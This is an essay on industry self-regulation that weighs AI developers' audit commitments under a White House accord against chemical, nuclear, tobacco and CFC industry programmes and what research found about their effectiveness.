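Two developers might each have ten safety controls, four of which don't work. The first might hire a firm that helped design three of the working controls and ask it to examine only those three, while the second might let an evaluator with no ties to the company test all ten. The first would receive a clean report and the second a list of four failures, although their models are equally well protected. Both would have hired an external auditor, and a customer who saw only the results would probably choose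 the first.

Desai proposed that auditors disclose their business ties before they start, work to defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to an independent quality check. Their reports should state what they did not examine, which would expose the first developer in the example. She also wanted auditors to have minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain customers if accreditation became the norm. She is still right that the definitions are missing, and anyone can check this against the one-page text. Her financial interest matters more when judging the remedy, because strict accreditation could favour established audit firms over research groups such as METR, which know more about how models behave but less about formal auditing. Desai acknowledged that audits need both kinds of expertise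 and that neither kind qualifies someone to assess everything.

She also warned that an auditor must be able to report bad news without pressure to soften it. That is difficult when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor and sets the scope of the audit. A board committee could protect the auditor by hiring it directly, but "independent" is just as vague when applied to directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him.

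Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the December deadline with the evaluators they admitted in the autumn, since the accord allows for an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. The other four signers will provide better evidence of whether the accord changed anything, particularly if they publish their auditors' names and terms. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, offer a rough comparison. If they appoint similar auditors over the same winter, customer pressure or the example of Anthropic and OpenAI would be a more likely explanation than the accord, though they might also be copying the signers.

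## Chemical makers and nuclear operators: two industry programmes after disasters

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each accident damaged the reputation of a whole industry, and each time the companies jointly promised to do better. The nuclear utilities set up an institute that inspects their plants and shows their chief executives one another's grades. The plants' record then improved greatly, though it is unclear how much the institute contributed. The chemical companies' programme, Responsible Care, at first left members to assess themselves, and researchers found that members did not reduce pollution faster than companies that had never joined.

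### Six codes and no expulsions

Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1985, and the members of the main American trade association ratified their own version in 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones.

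The association made the programme a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, the safety of industrial processes, employees' health, distribution, the handling of products by suppliers and customers, and emergency planning with local communities.

The codes required companies to organise certain activities but not to achieve particular results. For instance, a member had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could decide how much to reduce. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by either phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

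Every year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify it. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but by 2000 it had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was part of the reason for the lack of expulsions, because it limits how far rivals can punish one another.

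One of the promises was that members would make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested this by telephoning 192 member facilities with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the required information. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes this result as unsurprising, because the peer reviewers did not audit companies or look for violations of regulations.

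### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied about 3,600 plants belonging to roughly 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members of the programme, and by 1996, 160 were. American plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so they had figures for both members and non-members from before and after the programme began.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of spill that requires an emergency report. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released ten pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10 + 1, or 11. They then estimated what each plant would normally emit given its size and industry, and measured how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

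Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. They therefore considered the evidence of slower improvement weak, but were more confident that members had not improved faster.

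The industry as a whole did much better, reducing its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with less than 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution mostly at non-member companies. Lenox mainly credited public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

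Another difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that expected trouble reducing their pollution joined to get help, membership would look harmful even if it did some good. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if regulators put pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, Dow must clean up there anyway, so joining Responsible Care costs it less. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too. Nothing else has changed at that plant, so a change in its emissions is probably due to membership.

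In an early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants did not become cleaner than comparable plants. In several calculations, their toxic air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher. In the final version, published in 2013 and based on 3,278 plants, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%, which would cancel almost four years of progress at the industry's average rate of 4% a year.

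The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it in Louisiana. If it did help, emissions in Louisiana would fall for a reason unrelated to Responsible Care, and the programme would look more effective than it was. An error in this assumption therefore can't explain the increase.

### Why a dirty company joins

Free riders may join a programme like this to benefit from its good reputation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the related problems of adverse selection, in which poor performers are especially keen to join, and moral hazard, in which members make less effort because nobody can see what they do.

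Suppose membership earns a company $2 million a year in goodwill, and following the codes properly would cost it $5 million. If nobody checks, the company gains $2 million by joining and doing nothing, but loses $3 million by joining and complying. If the association starts inspecting members and expelling those that don't comply, the company would rather leave than spend the $5 million. Expulsion would make the membership list more accurate, but it would make this company comply only if membership were worth more than the cost of complying.

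Membership could even make a company less careful. King and Lenox compared it to insurance, because after an accident a member could argue that it had followed accepted practice. A company that feels protected has less reason to spend money on preventing accidents.

### Fewer accidents, but little from certification

Responsible Care seems to have worked better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001. It counted work-related accidents, which the pair's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* defines as those causing at least one death or three hospitalisations. Membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members' plants with similar non-members' plants instead gave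 a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods suggest a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

The likely reason is self-interest. An explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A company can therefore gain by following its rivals' advice on preventing explosions, even if nobody checks. AI companies share jailbreaks with one another for a similar reason.

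From 2005 the association required every member to have an outside auditor certify its management system, and to renew the certificate every three years. The research on pollution may have helped bring this about. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping the programme "achieve its promise".

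Later studies don't show that certification achieved much. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' and non-members' emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. In 2014 Li and colleagues had cited an early draft of the emissions study as evidence that members reduced their pollution after certification, but that result is not in the published version.

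One possible explanation is that the auditors certified management systems, not emissions. A company with unambitious targets could pass if it had good procedures for meeting them. The auditors that AI companies appoint under the White House accord may face the same problem.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes encouraging figures. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so readers can't tell whether the programme contributed to the reduction.

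### How nuclear operators grade one another

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Three decades later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it as a possible model for oil companies. Its 2011 report describes the system as it then worked:

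1. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying a plant's data and two weeks at the plant. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that visit alone.
2. INPO graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and the plant's managers wrote down what they would do about each problem.
3. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, which had last happened in the late 1980s.
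4. The industry's mutual insurer looked at the grades and charged the best plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever left.
5. If INPO found serious problems at a plant, it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that can order a reactor to close.

INPO gave a 3 or a 4 to between 10% and 15% of plants, or roughly seven to ten of the 66 sites. Executives took notice. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at the company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO also matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

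INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984. Some employees were sleeping at work. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, which a panel convened by INPO condemned, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. This is strong evidence that INPO was willing to embarrass a member, but the process took more than three years, and the NRC, not INPO, closed the plant.

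The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over 100 interviews to explain why utilities accepted this treatment. An accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each depended on the others' competence. Rees considered INPO a surprising success for self-regulation, but he did not think it had succeeded alone. King and Lenox quote his description of the NRC, which could punish a utility that ignored its peers, as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

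### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors were running about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010. The National Commission also noted far fewer emergency shutdowns. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said that just under 70% of plants now need only INPO's lightest level of monitoring, and that the industry has beaten its target for reducing serious events every year since 2020 (Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

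These are before-and-after comparisons, and nobody can compare members with non-members because every nuclear utility belongs. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all companies adopt a programme at the same time. The government was also inspecting the plants throughout, and the presidential commission that led to INPO had called for strict official standards too. The share of time that a reactor runs is partly a measure of profit, so a utility has good reason to increase it whether or not anyone is grading its safety.

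INPO's secrecy makes the problem worse. Plant managers may be more candid when they know the findings will not reach the newspapers, but outsiders can't check whether plants with poor grades later improved. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it. Its board members also come from the utilities. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls it unusual for an industry to give a body it oversees so much authority over the industry's own members.

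Peer pressure did not always overcome commercial pressure, either. In 1996, 17 years after the utilities founded INPO, government inspectors assessed Maine Yankee, a deteriorating plant. *Performance Issues Related to Ownership Structure* (Callan, 1997) recounts that the inspectors partly blamed the pressure to produce cheap power, which had left too little money for repairs. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He argues that INPO is a monopoly run by large utilities, with no reason to weigh the cost of its demands or to welcome new competitors.

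INPO probably made reactors safer, given what happened at Peach Bottom and how seriously executives took its grades. But the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce its members' pollution, because researchers could compare members with non-members only for Responsible Care.

### Which differences could explain the results

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO around 2010 | AI developers in December 2026 |
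|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 160 of about 1,500 chemical companies in 1996 | All 26 nuclear utilities | Six signers of the White House accord |
| Who checks | The company, with peer reviews from 1996 | Visiting teams that include other utilities' staff | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI; auditors due at all six by the end of the year |
| Who learns the results | The association | All the chief executives, the insurer and sometimes the regulator | The company's directors, and the public if evaluators publish |
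| Cost of doing badly | Almost none | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible closure | No penalty under the accord; fines under some laws |
| Competition for customers | Strong | Weak | Very strong |

The two older programmes differed in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. But the association added peer reviews to Responsible Care in 1996 and outside certification in 2005, and neither seems to have made much difference to pollution. Inspection alone is therefore unlikely to explain INPO's better record.

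King and Lenox thought the chemical makers' programme lacked penalties imposed by outsiders who knew enough to judge its members. This fits the example of the company that would rather lose $2 million in goodwill than spend $5 million on compliance. A utility that defied INPO risked its insurance and the right to run its reactor, which were worth far more than the cost of most repairs. INPO's small membership probably helped too, since 26 chief executives can question one another in a single room.

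Weak competition is the other leading explanation. When Rees studied the nuclear industry, government regulation limited competition between utilities. An engineer from one utility could spend two weeks inside another's plant without learning much that would help their employer win the other's customers.

### Could AI developers copy INPO?

The National Commission thought oil companies could copy some of the nuclear operators' programme. It expected difficulties because oil companies have valuable secrets, use rapidly changing technology and might face antitrust claims if they cooperated on safety. There were also many more oil companies than nuclear operators, and they were very different from one another. AI developers share the first three problems, but the leading ones are few enough to meet together, as they did at the White House in September.

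The commissioners also insisted that the industry's main lobby group should not run the new body, because nobody would trust it to police the companies it represented. The Frontier Model Forum has a policy against lobbying, so it might meet that condition, but it does not inspect its members.

Borrowing inspectors from rivals would be the hardest part for AI developers to copy. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks studying how Anthropic trains its models could learn things that are very valuable to OpenAI. INPO already faces a mild form of this problem, because companies developing new kinds of reactor compete with one another and want to protect their designs. Gallier reports that INPO is therefore drafting non-disclosure agreements before it talks to some of them. Outside evaluators such as METR, which don't sell models, are a more practical choice for AI.

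The annual meeting would be easier to imitate. If the chief executives of the accord's six signers had to hear one another's audit results and explain their own bad ones, each would learn whether the others were keeping their promises. Sharing results would not limit anyone's output, so it should be easier to defend under competition law than an agreement to slow down, as long as the results did not reveal prices or release dates.

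Inspections every two years would be far too infrequent for AI companies, though. A developer that released a major model every three months would release eight between visits. INPO now also continuously monitors the same kinds of performance data from all its plants, an approach that would suit AI companies better.

The developers also have less reason to feel responsible for one another. Morris said nuclear companies "sink or swim together". The Hugging Face break-in led politicians to demand rules for the whole AI industry, but an AI company can also profit from a rival's accident by taking its customers. American developers also need no licence to train or release a model, although officials have occasionally held a model back. In November, Dario Amodei proposed giving the government power to block risky training, which would come closer to the NRC's authority over reactors. A FINRA-style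 body with legal backing could apply some of the same pressure.

Even if AI companies built all of this, outsiders might not be able to tell whether it worked. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made every large plant report its emissions, and they warned that a similar study would be "almost impossible" in many other industries. The incident reports that California now requires help, but they cover rare events. Researchers would also need regular figures that all developers, including those that have signed nothing, calculate the same way.

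## Tobacco and refrigerant makers: a statement against regulation and one for it

In January 1954, American cigarette companies published an advertisement promising to put people's health first and to pay for research on smoking. They kept insisting for more than 40 years that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer. In September 1986, an alliance of companies that made or used CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, endorsed international limits on them. A treaty followed within a year, though it was stricter than the companies had wanted. Both groups' motives are unusually well documented, because lawsuits exposed the cigarette makers' internal papers, and officials at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, talked to researchers.

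### How a public relations firm shaped the Frank Statement

In December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies linking smoking to lung cancer had made them fear for the industry's existence, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They hired Hill & Knowlton, the country's most influential public relations firm.

In *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, the historian Allan Brandt describes how the firm's founder, John Hill, who had quit smoking for his health a decade earlier, chose a strategy. Hill and his staff considered attacking the researchers personally or assuring everyone that cigarettes were safe, but rejected both ideas as short-sighted. The public would discount anything that looked like advertising, but it trusted scientists to be disinterested. Hill therefore wanted the companies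 to gain control of the science, and his staff began looking for researchers who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer.

The companies also agreed not to compete on health. In a planning memo quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the firm recorded that no company would claim that a filter, better tobacco or anything else made its brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". Askell and her co-authors worry that competition makes AI developers careless, but the cigarette makers gave up the one kind of competition that might have made their product safer.

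Their advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", appeared on 4 January 1954 in more than 400 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers. The text is in the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *TIRC Announced*. The signers called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business", and said they did not believe their products were harmful. They promised to pay for joint research, put a respected scientist in charge of it, and appoint an advisory board of scientists with no stake in the industry. They did not offer to warn customers or accept regulation, and they did not say what evidence would change their minds.

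In 1954 people could still honestly doubt the link. Judge Gladys Kessler found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. The companies' use of the research money and their statements after 1964 count against them more than the wording of the advertisement does.

### What the research money bought

Hill & Knowlton ran the new Tobacco Industry Research Committee from one floor below its offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Cigarette executives sat on its board, and it paid for "special projects" designed to produce favourable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits. Lawyers were closely involved. In 1965, for example, a Yale professor sent the council's lawyer a request for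 money to study data suggesting that cancers were no worse in smokers than in non-smokers.

The companies argued in court that they had meant their promises and kept them throughout the council's existence. They had paid for research, but they had promised the public that it would be independent, and they controlled the organisation that distributed the money.

Their internal documents were more damaging because they showed that the companies had increasingly accepted in private that smoking causes disease, while publicly calling it an open question. After a nine-month trial, Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had run a racketeering enterprise to deceive smokers. The government had listed the Frank Statement as the first of 148 fraudulent acts. However, Kessler found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately held back less hazardous designs. In 2009 the appeals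 court upheld most of the ruling but ordered that the two trade organisations be dismissed from the case.

*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports that the companies' 1998 settlement with American states had already required them to dissolve the research council, and that Kessler's ruling barred them from re-creating it.

### How a promise of research delays a rule

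Paying for research helped the industry even before it produced any results. Brandt's book, as quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*, explains that sponsorship "implied that existing studies were inadequate or flawed". Sponsorship also made the companies look like participants in science when they were opposing it. A politician who wanted to avoid a fight with them could say the results were not in yet.

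The research can also make the evidence against smoking look weaker without being false. Suppose officials will act once 90% of studies on the causes of lung cancer point to smoking, and 18 out of 20 do. The industry then pays for ten more studies, on air pollution, viruses and heredity, and each finds some small effect. Now only 18 out of 30 studies, or 60%, point to smoking, although none of the new ones contradicts the old ones. A newspaper reader might count studies this way, though careful scientists would not.

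Promised research can go on indefinitely unless the sponsor says in advance what result would settle the matter. The cigarette makers never specified one, so they could answer each new finding by asking for another study.

It is hard to say how long the Frank Statement itself delayed regulation. Congress first required warning labels in 1965, 11 years after the advertisement and one year after the Surgeon General's report. Some of that wait would have happened anyway while the evidence accumulated. The industry probably gained more from repeating its message for decades than from the one-day advertisement.

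Tobacco companies later used voluntary agreements for a similar purpose. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that a 1989 planning document for a large British company showed the industry knew such agreements did not work. Companies promoted them anyway, to prevent binding rules and to improve their access to governments.

### The CFC makers change sides

The CFC industry at first responded in much the same way. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont and other chemical companies funded $3 million to $5 million of academic research and asked politicians to wait two or three years for answers. When the US Environmental Protection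 Agency (EPA) proposed wider restrictions in 1980, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist them.

But in a 1975 newspaper advertisement, DuPont had promised to stop making the gases if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. The Greenpeace critique *Du Pont* contrasts this promise with a trade magazine's report two weeks later that the company's chairman had called the ozone-depletion theory "utter nonsense". DuPont could also decide for itself which evidence was reputable, but the advertisement gave critics a specific promise to hold it to.

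The industry's position then changed quickly:

- In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted.
- In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began a review and concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone.
- That September the Alliance announced its support for international limits, and DuPont followed.
- In September 1987 representatives of 46 nations adopted the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC production at 1986 levels and required cuts in use of 20% by mid-1994 and another 30% by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.
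- In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would phase out its CFC production entirely.
- In June 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

DuPont set out its new position in a statement in September 1986. The company saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, but it could not say what rate of growth would be safe, so it thought it "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" through a UN treaty. It gave no figure for the limit, but said companies could introduce substitutes in about five years if they had the right incentives.

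### Science, foreign rivals and profit

New science explains DuPont's 1988 decision to stop production better than it explains the Alliance and DuPont's change of position in 1986. In 1986, scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine or something natural had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and DuPont's statement did not mention the hole. By March 1988, aircraft measurements had tied the hole to chlorine. DuPont's managers later said that nobody had discussed money in the week they decided to stop production. Maxwell and Briscoe were sceptical, because the company had already begun moving towards substitutes in 1986 and knew that the panel's findings would bring tighter rules.

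Faced with the threat of US-only rules, the companies wanted a treaty because it would at least restrict their foreign rivals too. In the 1970s the United States had banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays while European governments had not, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. By 1986 the head of the Alliance and DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs both thought that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted.

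The prospect of profit made a treaty easier to accept. The two main CFCs earned little by then, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that while CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on regulation. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later explained that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*.

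The last two motives reinforce each other. Suppose an American producer would earn $100 million a year with no new rules, $60 million if only the United States restricts CFCs, and $80 million under a treaty. Let *q* be the probability that the United States restricts CFCs alone if there is no treaty. Without a treaty, the producer would earn an average of 100 − 40*q* million dollars a year, so it should support the treaty if *q* is above one half. If substitutes raise its earnings under a treaty to $90 million, it should support the treaty if *q* is above one quarter.

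Profit alone does not explain DuPont's position, though. DuPont had known of possible substitutes since the late 1970s, but it stopped funding research on them in the early 1980s, when the pressure for regulation eased, and resumed when the pressure returned. The new business also disappointed DuPont in some ways. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs.

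### How much the 1986 statement contributed

Falkner writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) that DuPont "single-handedly" broke the industry's united opposition to international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe give the Alliance a larger role. In their account, DuPont worked through the Alliance to win over the companies that used CFCs, and waited for the Alliance's announcement before making its own. The joint statement thus let DuPont change sides without breaking with its customers.

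The industry's admission that it could replace CFCs in about five years may have mattered more than its support for a treaty, because the admission gave its opponents a much stronger case for a phase-out.

But the companies did not ask for the cuts that governments agreed at Montreal. By late November 1986, American negotiators were aiming for a freeze followed by reductions of as much as 95%, according to a document published by the Reagan Library (2024). DuPont wanted a limit on growth. *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that just after the treaty was agreed, DuPont's spokeswoman still said mandatory cutbacks were unnecessary. The industry's statement probably made a treaty easier to reach, but governments, under pressure from scientists and campaigners, decided how strict it would be.

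The companies' later conduct is better evidence of their sincerity than the text. Falkner notes that they could have obstructed the treaty country by country. Instead, 13 producers pooled their safety tests on substitutes, and DuPont spent more than $75 million researching substitutes in 1988 and 1989. They did resist early limits on HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. In 2014 the Alliance, by then renamed, supported treaty limits on HFCs, another group of substitutes, because they warm the climate (ACHR News, *Alliance Supports Covering HFCs under Montreal Protocol*, 2014).

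### Telling delay from support

A reader in 1954 or 1986 had no access to the companies' internal papers, but could have checked three things.

| | Cigarette makers, 1954 | CFC companies, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Did they ask for rules that would bind them? | No | Yes, in a UN treaty |
| Did they name a limit? | No | They accepted the idea of one, but DuPont gave no figure |
| Who controlled the research money? | The companies, through a committee run by their public relations firm | The companies for some of it, but governments ran much of the decisive research |

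The two cases differ most clearly on the first question. A company that asks for a binding rule may get a stricter one than it wanted, as DuPont did, while a company that offers research keeps control of what happens next. "Pacing the Frontier" is the AI statement closest to the CFC companies' request, because its signers wanted tools that could restrain their own employers, though they named no limit either.

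The second question is less decisive than it seems, because a company can support a limit and let governments choose the number. For the third question, a promise of independence is not enough, because the cigarette makers promised that too. Outsiders need to know who appoints the people who award the grants, and whether researchers can publish results the sponsors dislike.

These cases don't show whether signers are acting from public spirit. The Montreal Protocol was good for the ozone layer, but it also favoured large chemical companies over small producers in developing countries, so DuPont could fairly have been accused of regulatory capture, as AI companies are now.

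### Where the comparison with AI fails

The leaders of several AI companies have said publicly that their products could cause a catastrophe, which is nearly the opposite of what the cigarette makers said. An AI company that wanted to delay regulation would be more likely to agree that the danger is serious and call for more work on measuring it. That would be harder to recognise as a delaying tactic, because better measurements are needed.

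Governments could measure CFCs in tonnes. The chemical industry's trade association already had a reliable system for reporting production, and a few large companies made most of the CFCs. A country that used 100,000 tonnes in 1986 knew it had to cut to 80,000 and then 50,000. AI has no such unit, because although regulators can count computing power, developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount.

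CFC makers could also sell their customers a substitute. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs. A substitute that costs ten times as much adds $18 to the price, less than 4%, and the refrigerator still keeps food cold. In AI, the dangerous abilities are often the ones customers want. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help repair a system or break into it. The closest equivalent to a substitute would be an equally capable model with safeguards that reliably prevent misuse and loss of control. In 1986 DuPont could say that its substitutes were about five years away, but no AI developer can say with similar confidence when such a model will be ready.
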